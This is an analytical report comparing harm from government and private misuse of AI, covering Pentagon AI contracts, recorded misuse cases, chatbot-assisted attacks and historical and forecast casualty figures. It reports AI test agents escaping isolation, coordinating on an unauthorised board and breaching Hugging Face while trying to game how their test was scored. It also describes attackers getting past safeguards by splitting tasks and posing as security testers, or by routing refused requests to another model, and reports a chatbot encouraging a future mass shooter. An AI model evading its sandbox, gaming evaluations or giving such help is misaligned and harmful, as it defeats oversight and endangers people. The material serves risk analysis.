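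OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits look at least as strict as the ones Anthropic wanted, which would make it odd that OpenAI got a contract while Anthropic was blacklisted.

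The detailed wording may explain it. A surveillance clause adds to the limits in "all lawful purposes" only if it forbids surveillance that the law permits. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater", but he was criticising a rival. Lin's ruling suggests another explanation, that the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's public criticism than to the limits. The blacked-out pages might show which explanation is right.

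Less is known about Google and xAI, neither of which answered The Intercept's questions. On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies to use AI on classified networks, and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists an eighth, Oracle. The announcement allows "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumes that the other companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but that is a guess. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one unnamed contractor said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations.

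The list also includes Reflection, a start-up that DW says makes powerful open-source AI. If an agency runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer may have even less influence over its use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

### An office assistant and a war network

Reports about "the Pentagon's AI" often mix up two kinds of system. GenAI.mil is an unclassified platform for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini there in August. The platform can handle sensitive unclassified data, and the military version of ChatGPT is for work such as planning, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms.

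Models on the classified networks can help with intelligence and operations. These networks include the Maven system that US forces used in Iran. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work, including all of the work on Maven, had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers. He said depending on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

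The number of GenAI.mil users is therefore a poor measure of the risk of war. Most of them are doing office work, while a much smaller group on a classified network could affect a decision to attack. One official told Vincent that work he did in 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, partly because he couldn't build agents or connect GenAI.mil to his inbox. He was limited mainly by a clumsy product, and a better one would remove that limit without any change in the rules.

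The quick switch also shows how little one supplier can achieve by refusing. Anthropic kept its two limits, and within months the Pentagon had several replacement suppliers. The refusal may have helped to set a standard if their contracts contain similar limits. Otherwise, it mainly changed which company's model the military uses.

### Public rules for states

The law that "all lawful purposes" refers to has large gaps on military AI. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09, revised in January 2023) doesn't ban them. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, both before development and before deployment, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

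The directive is about weapons, so software that only recommends targets to a person largely falls outside it. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Changing a contract clause would at least require the supplier's agreement, which is one reason a company might want a limit in its contract even if the department already has a similar policy.

Two government pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear use differ in scope, and inspectors can't check compliance with either. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The later understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covered only the decision itself. The 2022 pledge is broader because it includes the intelligence that reaches a leader, but it still allows AI to contribute to that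 intelligence as long as people are involved.

The UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. A resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command passed in 2025, although the United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions can put pressure on governments but aren't binding.

The European Union's AI Act binds companies and public bodies, but it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it can cover a private contractor's work but not a defence ministry's use of AI to hire office staff. A company that sells a model to both the public and an army must still follow the act's rules for the public product. The act may therefore make some military models safer indirectly, but it does not regulate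 what an army does with them.

### Who can detect, refuse, stop or punish a harmful use

Private users have fewer rights on paper, but whether anyone can enforce the limits on them depends mostly on how they get the model.

| | A ministry with its own version | A user of a hosted model | A user of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Colleagues, inspectors, legislators and journalists; often not the supplier | The provider, in real time; police | Police or intelligence services, usually from what the user does outside the model |
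| Refuse | Officers and officials; the model, for whatever refusals remain | The model and the provider's filters | The model, until somebody trains the refusals out |
| Stop | Commanders, ministers, courts, or a legislature that cuts funding | The provider, by closing the account; police | Police, or a seller who withholds materials; nobody can recall the weights |
| Punish | Military and civilian courts, voters, other states | The provider and criminal courts | Criminal courts; the developer, if the user broke a licence |

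The ministry's column lists the most people who could intervene, but many of them work for the same government. Suppose that four officials each have a 50% chance of blocking a harmful order. If they decide independently, at least one will block it about 94% of the time. If they all follow the defence minister's lead, the chance may be only 50%. The controls on a ministry are therefore weakest when its leaders want to do the harm, as in a campaign of repression.

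Someone planning a private attack has to evade the state's police and spies, and risks prison. But if he uses downloaded weights, the police may have nothing to notice until he buys equipment or tells someone about his plan.

A provider also has more power than a private user but less than a government. A private user who is refused has to look for another model. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, the Pentagon found other models and also punished Anthropic.

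### Rules on paper and use in practice

Written limits record promises, and what users do can be very different. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Business of Military AI* warns that Congress and the public often can't see whether military AI complies with the laws of war. Because companies treat many systems as trade secrets, even the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor them. The Pentagon has also sharply reduced its testing of major weapons.

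A contract that permits every lawful use doesn't show that the military uses the model for everything the law allows. Commanders may avoid a lawful use because they don't trust the software or because their orders are stricter than the contract.

The Intercept notes that the US military used Claude in its bombing of Iran despite Hegseth's ban. This was not necessarily a violation, because the ban allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude for up to six months.

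Records of actual use would be better evidence than any contract. Some already exist for Claude Gov, whose monitoring tool attaches risk scores to prompts. Anthropic can't read them, but an inspector with the right clearance might be able to look up the highest-scoring prompts and see what the users wanted, whether the model refused and what the users did next.

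## Recorded misuse by hackers, criminals and extremists

Developers of public AI services can see far more of what their customers do than Anthropic can see of how Claude Gov is used, and some have published accounts of the worst cases. Most of the public record of private misuse comes from these accounts, police evidence and interviews with militants. It includes a great deal of theft and some killing, but nothing near a million deaths, and a government was probably behind the best-known case.

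### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group went after about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days tracing the campaign and closed accounts as it found them.

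The hackers built a system that broke each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive testing. After a person chose a target, Claude explored the network, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way in, then waited for a person to approve the break-in. Later it sorted stolen data by intelligence value, and people made the final decision about what to take.

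Anthropic says that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and its two worked examples fit that claim. In one, the model worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, the model worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore supplied about 1% to 14% of the working time. But neither example includes designing the attack system, which may have taken more skill than any of the tasks the system assigned, and the few human minutes included the decision to attack.

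Outsiders were sceptical of Anthropic's claims. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Experts cited in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought the company had played down the role of humans. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* points to the low success rate, with only a few break-ins from dozens of attempts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

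Tentler's request is the hardest to answer because Anthropic published neither logs nor the evidence behind its attribution to China, so nobody outside the company can check the percentage or the culprit. The success rate is a weaker objection. If "a handful" means five, the hackers got into one target in six, which a spy agency might consider a very good result for so little staff time. LeCun may be right about the company's motives, but a report meant only to frighten people would probably have left out Anthropic's admission that Claude often overstated its findings, claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries.

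If the attribution is right, the campaign was government use of an ordinary commercial service, so terms negotiated with an army would have made no difference. If the hackers were ordinary criminals, the campaign would count as private misuse instead, but Anthropic would have the same options for stopping them.

### Theft, extortion and a failed rocket

Private criminals were doing similar things on a smaller scale even earlier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation run with Claude Code. It also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays). Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026)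 reports that about two thirds of those accounts had used AI for offensive tools such as malware.

The most detailed cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Some attackers used stolen access keys to run programs on other people's paid accounts.

| Actor | Access | What Claude contributed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Hosted service | Ran much of the phishing and rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe; mail records taken from at least eight |
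| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | Hosted service, partly with victims' keys | Searched for passwords, explored networks and copied data | Over a terabyte stolen from one technology provider; access to systems holding tens of millions of airline passengers' records |
| A lone French-speaking activist | Stolen keys only | Helped write attack code and build a search engine for stolen personal data | Access to at least 14 of 42 political and related targets; people's political ties exposed |
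| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Hosted service | Looked for unknown flaws in security products, partly unattended | About 50 organisations targeted; students' and citizens' data stolen |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Hosted service, with disguised requests | Wrote guidance software | One rocket test, which apparently failed |

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The activist is its best example, since one person did what would once have needed a team. But he also built his own tool for finding stolen keys, so he was not a novice. Anthropic also notes that the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched machines, and that in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. AI mainly reduced the labour needed, which should lead to more attacks but not necessarily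 worse ones.

Anthropic reports no deaths from any of this theft. The closest thing to physical sabotage was the extortionists' claim that they could control the current in an energy company's home car chargers. Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, appear in only one case, in which somebody tried to copy a model's abilities. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed.

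Several of these actors are hard to classify as government or private. According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the Russian group's methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group therefore belongs with GTG-1002 on the government side. The two undergraduates collected material that matched Chinese intelligence priorities, but one was applying for jobs at a security company. The rocket engineers could count as either, because the Houthi movement governs much of northern Yemen but is not widely recognized as its government.

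The same is true of the scientists whose work on dangerous viruses and toxins Anthropic disclosed in September. Anthropic says they are working researchers and doesn't claim that they intended harm. Its filters limited the researcher planning bird flu experiments to its weakest models, so Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. An online platform serving virologists got around the filters by sending the requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the people who ran it, but they were back within days.

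### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

Misuse has come closest to killing people in physical attacks. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, having fatally shot himself just beforehand. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the model had given him publicly available information along with warnings. In May 2025 a bomber killed himself and injured four people at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said he had looked up explosives with an AI chat program, which they didn't name. As far as is known, both men used hosted services, and neither attack killed anyone else.

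On 10 February 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them children, at home and at a school. She had talked to ChatGPT about building and using firearms over the previous eight months, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). The model encouraged her when she showed it a homemade gun part and offered to help when the part malfunctioned. It also wrote violent fantasies with her and estimated how many people a gunman might hit.

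OpenAI had closed one of her accounts in June 2025 over scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees wanted to alert the authorities, but the company didn't, and it found her second account only after the shooting. This is the best-documented case of a model giving practical help to someone who went on to kill many people. But the help increased the death toll only if the part she discussed made the attack deadlier and she couldn't have fixed it using a video or a forum post.

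In other cases the connection is weaker. Prosecutors in Massachusetts have charged a teenager with murdering his mother and brother in August 2026. CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026) says he had asked the chatbot for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family. His request may reveal what he was thinking without having contributed to the crime.

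The largest count of cases comes from a list given to the British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that the list contains more than 30 cases, involving eleven AI models and over 70 deaths. One was the November 2025 car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi, which killed more than a dozen people. The plotters allegedly researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and gives the wrong month for Tumbler Ridge, so its figures may be inaccurate.

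Even if the figures are right, they count deaths in attacks where AI played some part in the planning, whether or not AI caused them. Chatbots are so common that many attackers would use one even if it made no difference to the attack. If a fifth of people consulted a chatbot about most of their projects, for example, investigators would expect to find incriminating chats in about 30 of 150 attacks. To find out whether AI increases the number of deaths, researchers would need to compare attackers who used it with similar ones who didn't, and nobody seems to have done that.

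*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, is a more careful collection. It examines twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which chatbots were used. It leaves out propaganda and looks only at whether AI helped prepare an attack. Twelve is a small number for two continents over nearly two years, though it includes only plots that the authorities or journalists discovered.

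### Organised militants

Groups may gain more than lone attackers because their members can share what they learn. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, studied the jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province, through 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to Ingram in *The handler was the app*. Members used ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons, and the groups had specialised units and training for this, ADF Magazine reports.

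The former members also said that fighters used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around a military base, copying a stunt from a film. Eighteen of the fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Ingram writes that they then took the base. If the story is true, it is among the clearest recorded cases of deaths that followed from acting on a model's advice.

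The interviews are better evidence of influence than a chat log, because the fighters could explain what they did with the chatbots' answers. The fighters have since left their groups, though, and may exaggerate or misremember. Some said their group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich found that its use of AI remained conventional. These groups had killed thousands of people before chatbots existed, so the number of deaths AI added is again unknown.

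No public case establishes that an attacker's use of AI caused a death that would not otherwise have happened, though the evidence is suggestive for Tumbler Ridge and for the militants in West Africa. AI helps with so many ordinary tasks that it would be surprising if it had never helped a killer, but a plausible guess about a few deaths is not evidence that misuse could kill a million people.

### The part played by open-weight models

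The reports on physical attacks by individuals mostly name ChatGPT, a hosted service. DeepSeek is available both as public weights and as an ordinary app, and the accounts of the West African study don't specify which the militants used.

The clearest uses of a model on the user's own machines are in weapons development. A Chinese researcher linked to military institutes used Claude to help build software for jamming radars and ranking air-defence targets, and connected the software to a self-hosted model. Anthropic saw the software's default scenario change to 12 targets in Taiwan. If the researcher was working for the state, this was government use. A team of Russian freelancers also used Claude to design a swarm of attack drones, each carrying a small language model that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. The team tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some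 of its code onto real circuit boards.

Anthropic doesn't think the freelancers were a state entity, although they claimed to have Russian government funding. Their small model was presumably open-weight, and no provider could have switched it off in flight. But they needed a hosted frontier model to write the software, and Anthropic stopped them at that stage. This suggests that for now the two kinds of model complement each other, and that restricting frontier models can still hinder someone who already has a small open-weight one.

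### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. No attacker had told them to. OpenAI was testing its own agents' hacking skills, and on 20 July found that they had probably carried out the attack. METR's independent investigation, published in August, describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

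The breach was an accident rather than government use or private misuse, since OpenAI didn't direct its agents at Hugging Face and no outsider had gained control of them. Adding up the risks from governments and private attackers leaves out such accidents, which could happen even to an army with perfect discipline or a public AI service with perfect filters. Counting the breach as a cyberattack by a "private user" because OpenAI is a private company would overstate the risk from private misuse.

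### Whose misuse gets recorded

Recorded cases may understate the misuse of downloaded models, because hosted services keep logs while downloaded models send none to their developer. Suppose 100 attackers use hosted models and 100 use downloaded ones. If providers or police discover 40 of the first group and five of the second, 40 of the 45 recorded cases will involve hosted models, even though both kinds were equally common. According to HeadTopics, Adam Hadley, head of the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, told the Southport Inquiry that people can question an altered local model as often as they like.

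Developers also miss cases on their own services, as the second Tumbler Ridge account shows, and they choose which of the cases they find to publish. Anthropic says that its case studies "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel examples. Such examples can show that a kind of misuse is possible, but counting them won't show how often it happens. A company that publishes a lot may look more dangerous than one that publishes nothing, and the most popular chatbot will appear in the most police files even if it is no worse than the others.

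A developer may report misuse to look vigilant or make its product seem powerful, but admitting that the product helped a killer risks lawsuits and lost customers. News coverage can also make a careful claim more alarming. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* states that researchers used Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons", which the company had not claimed. The National (2026) quotes a social media complaint that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable statements uncritically. Independent access to a sample of the logs would help with both problems.

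Tests by outsiders avoid some of this bias because they don't depend on catching anyone. In Tech Against Terrorism's test of 27 models, 32% of requests based on real terrorist cases produced usable information (DW). Federal investigators posing as ordinary users also got four leading chatbots to help plan attacks (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). If help is that easy to get, refusals can't be the main reason the record contains so few large attacks. A shortage of willing people or practical skill is a more likely explanation.

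### The rule of three

The most reassuring fact in the record is that no private attacker has caused a catastrophe with AI. How reassuring it should be depends on how long people have been watching. If the chance of a catastrophe is $p$ in every year, independently of the other years, the chance of seeing none in $n$ years is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that the record still allows at 95% confidence is the one that would make such a run of luck only 5% likely:

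$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is rough for short periods, so the table also gives the exact limit.

| Years without a catastrophe | Limit by the rule of three | Exact limit on the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
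| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the world has had about four years of widely used chatbots. Those years alone can't rule out a yearly risk of 50%. Almost everyone believes the risk is lower, but for other reasons, such as the difficulty of laboratory work or the rarity of people who want mass death.

The record also does little to distinguish between the levels of risk that people argue about. Four years without a catastrophe are 96% likely if the yearly risk is 1%, and 99.6% likely if it is 0.1%. Yet if each catastrophe killed five million people, the higher risk would mean 50,000 expected deaths a year and the lower one 5,000. The same arithmetic applies to governments, which have also gone four years without an AI-assisted catastrophe.

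The rule of three applies only if the risk stays constant, but models have improved a great deal since 2022, so most of the four years of evidence comes from weaker ones. If only the time since Anthropic released its Mythos-class model in June 2026 counts, $n$ is about half a year, and the upper bound is an average of six catastrophes a year.

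## Historical frequencies and expert forecasts

The record on chatbots covers only four years, but scholars have counted the victims of wars, massacres and terrorism over a much longer period. Their figures show that, without AI, governments killed a million people far more often than private groups did. It is less clear how much we can learn from this about the risk that AI adds.

### Deaths by type of actor

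The figures below are rough, and historians dispute several of them.

| Event | Who did the killing | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | States | 50–85 million |
| China's Great Leap Forward, 1958–62 | One state, through famine | 15–55 million |
| Taiping rebellion, China, 1850–64 | A rebel movement and the Chinese state | 20 million or more |
| First World War | States | 15–20 million |
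| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | A state and allied militias | 500,000–800,000 |
| Terrorism worldwide in 2014, its worst year | Mostly large insurgent groups | About 44,000 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Al-Qaeda | Nearly 3,000 |

No single dataset covers all deaths from state and non-state violence. The Correlates of War project counts soldiers killed in battle since the early nineteenth century. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts battle deaths and deliberate killings of civilians since 1989, and the Global Terrorism Database covers attacks by non-state groups since 1970. All three largely leave out deaths from hunger and disease, which in many wars outnumber those from weapons.

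Terrorists killed roughly half a million people between 1970 and 2020, according to the Global Terrorism Database. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed 262 million people outside battle in the twentieth century. Many scholars think his figure is much too high, but even a tenth of it would be about fifty times the terrorist total, though it covers a period twice as long.

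The terrorism figure also overstates what small groups do. Most of the deaths in 2014 were in Iraq, Nigeria, Afghanistan, Pakistan and Syria, where insurgent groups such as Islamic State and Boko Haram had thousands of fighters and held territory. Ordinary murderers kill over 400,000 people a year worldwide, more than terrorists, but mostly one at a time.

The Taiping rebellion is the major exception. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had failed the Chinese civil service exams and believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. His sect grew into an army and captured Nanjing. Famine and disease caused many of the deaths in the war that followed. A private movement can therefore cause a catastrophe, though this one did so by becoming something like a state.

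### A few wars account for most of the deaths

In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed the 95 wars between states that the Correlates of War project lists for 1823 to 2003. These wars killed an average of more than 300,000 soldiers each, but the typical war killed closer to 10,000. Leaving out the Second World War cuts the average by about half, and leaving out both world wars brings it below 100,000.

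Clauset found that the larger wars roughly follow a power law. The chance that such a war kills at least $x$ soldiers is

$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-k}$$

where $x_0$ is about 7,000 battle deaths and $k$ is about 0.53. A war ten times as deadly is then only about 3.4 times as rare, so very large wars account for most of the expected deaths. By this formula, about 7% of the wars that pass 7,000 battle deaths also pass a million.

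When $k$ is below 1, the formula has no finite average. In practice the world's population limits how many people a war can kill, but the average death toll of past wars still tends to jump whenever a war sets a new record. An average of wars up to 1913 would have badly underestimated the deaths of the next forty years, and an average that includes 1945 could be just as wrong about a nuclear war.

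Large wars have been rarer since 1945, and some scholars think humanity has become more peaceful. Clauset calculated that the pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from chance. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found no good evidence that wars have become less likely to grow enormous once they start. But there are so few large wars to study that a real improvement could easily go undetected for decades. These analyses give more reason to avoid complacency than to doubt that nuclear deterrence works.

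Terrorist attacks follow a similar curve, but their frequency falls much faster as the death toll rises. Clauset and his colleagues estimated $k$ at about 1.4, which makes an attack ten times as deadly about 25 times as rare. One attack on the scale of 11 September occurred in the half-century to 2020. If the same curve holds for larger attacks, one that killed a million people would happen about once in 170,000 years.

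Nobody should trust that last figure, because the curve describes guns, bombs and hijacked aircraft, not contagious diseases.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet Union

The cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer than most private groups to having the wish and the means to kill on a huge scale. It had around 10,000 members in Japan, hundreds of millions of dollars, and trained scientists. From 1990 its members tried to spread botulinum toxin and later anthrax in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody. The anthrax was a vaccine strain, practically harmless to people.

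Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons worked better than its biological ones. Its attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and thousands more needed medical care. The cult had wanted to kill far more people.

Unlike Aum, the Soviet Union was able to mass-produce biological weapons. In 1972 it signed the treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and could produce several agents by the ton, including smallpox. It is not known to have used any of them in a war after signing.

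The Soviet biological weapons programme killed at least 66 people by accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

Aum failed to cause the mass death it wanted because it lacked the ability, while the Soviet government had the ability and chose not to use it. A model that gives competent advice threatens safety that depends on inability much more than safety that depends on restraint. With such a model, for example, the cult might have learned that its strain was harmless. That might not have been enough, because the cult was also badly organised and had other technical problems.

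A much deadlier accident may have happened two years before Sverdlovsk. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 was almost identical to one from the early 1950s, and many virologists suspect that it came from a vaccine trial or a laboratory. By one estimate, it killed about 700,000 people. If both the suspicion and the estimate are right, people have already caused an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 without intending an attack.

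### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm to be false. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered it. Relations between the superpowers were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

Petrov had good reason to doubt the warning because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar didn't confirm the launches. An officer might find it harder to doubt a system that combined several sources into one high-confidence report, especially if he couldn't tell whether the sources were independent. But better software might have recognised the reflections and never raised the alarm.

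Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, but others stood between the satellite warning and a launch, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. This one case is evidence that a human check can work, but it isn't enough to estimate how often such checks do.

Counts of nuclear close calls vary widely. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) compares six lists. The Future of Life Institute counts 24 between 1956 and 2016, or one every two and a half years. Bruno Tertrais, who included only cases where leaders very seriously considered using nuclear weapons, found three between 1945 and 2017.

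None of these incidents led to nuclear war. If there were 24 similar incidents, the highest plausible chance of war in each is about 12%, using the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates. If there were only three, it is 63%. A long list of close calls can mean either that the world has been lucky or that its safeguards work well, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

### When the past is a poor guide

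History is probably a better guide to what governments will do than to what private groups will do. For decades, nuclear-armed states have been able to kill millions, so the years without nuclear war are some evidence of their restraint. The absence of private attacks on that scale may only reflect a lack of ability, which AI could change.

Suppose that 20 private groups since 1970 have been willing to cause a million deaths, and that each had a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 0.02, so it is unsurprising that none occurred. If AI raised the chance to 5%, the expected number of successes among the next 20 groups would be one. The historical record would not show this higher risk until an attack succeeded.

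Terrorist attacks can become much deadlier without new technology. Hardly any attack before 2001 had killed more than a few hundred people. That year, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 with airliners, which had been flying for decades.

AI could also weaken the conditions that have restrained governments, such as time to check a warning and confidence that some weapons would survive an attack. But it would be changing an existing danger, and the past gives at least a rough idea of that danger's size. There is no comparable starting figure for private attacks on this scale.

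### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

When there are too few past events to calculate reliable frequencies, researchers ask people to estimate probabilities. Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the largest such study of nuclear experts. In 2024 they gave two surveys to 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. The typical participant spent nine hours on the surveys.

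The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' answers from 0.15% to 2.3%.

We can't tell from the 81 years since 1945 whether the experts or the superforecasters are right, because avoiding such a catastrophe for that long was likely under either forecast. At a constant yearly risk equivalent to the experts' figure, the chance of doing so was 82%, compared with 96% at the superforecasters' figure.

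The study's participants also forecast events relevant to the arguments about government use and private misuse. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance of an inadvertent nuclear detonation by 2030, defined as one in which a state wrongly believes it is under attack and fires back. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, and both would triple their forecast of catastrophe if it happened. The experts gave a 1% chance that a non-state group would acquire a nuclear weapon by 2030, and would double their forecast of catastrophe if one did.

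Neither missile submarines becoming easier to detect nor a terrorist attack in India blamed on Pakistan changed the median participant's forecast, though both events matter in arguments about escalation. This is modest evidence against the fears of a disarming strike and of a catalytic war. The evidence on catalytic war is weaker because similar terrorist attacks have happened before without leading to nuclear war, and a forecaster would learn little from another about how the worst one might end.

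### How far the forecasts can be trusted

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters have shown skill mostly on questions settled within one to six months. Longer forecasts of rare events are hard to check. In 2005, the median respondent to a survey of 79 security experts gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that was the more likely outcome even if the 20% estimate was right.

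Even good forecasters can disagree enormously. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a four-million-fold difference, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Participants in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 forecasting project, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%. They considered an accident or a false alarm the most likely route to nuclear escalation.

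Different panels can also contradict each other. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 forecasters, the superforecasters gave a median probability of about 1.8% that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. That is about 0.06% a year. Two years later, superforecasters on a different panel gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe killing 10 million, or 0.05% a year. These estimates can't both be right, because the chance of killing at least 10 million people can't be lower than the chance of killing 800 million.

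The participants weren't all the same, and the earlier tournament took place soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Still, a slightly higher probability for an event 80 times as deadly suggests that people don't adjust their estimates enough when the death threshold changes.

### AI's share of the nuclear risk

We found no panel that has directly estimated how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which professional forecasters instead judge whether measures to build trust between states would succeed.

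The closest figure comes from the second survey by Williams and colleagues. They asked participants to imagine that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had agreed on a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and had suspended the use of high-risk models in those systems. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%.

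These numbers don't measure AI's share of the risk. The proposal leaves out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, and it wouldn't stop an analyst from using a chatbot to summarise intelligence for a president, so the numbers may understate the danger from AI. They may also overstate it, because some participants may have given credit to the cooperation itself as well as to the removal of risky software. No participant thought the measure would increase the risk, which is unsurprising because it only suspends models already labelled high-risk.

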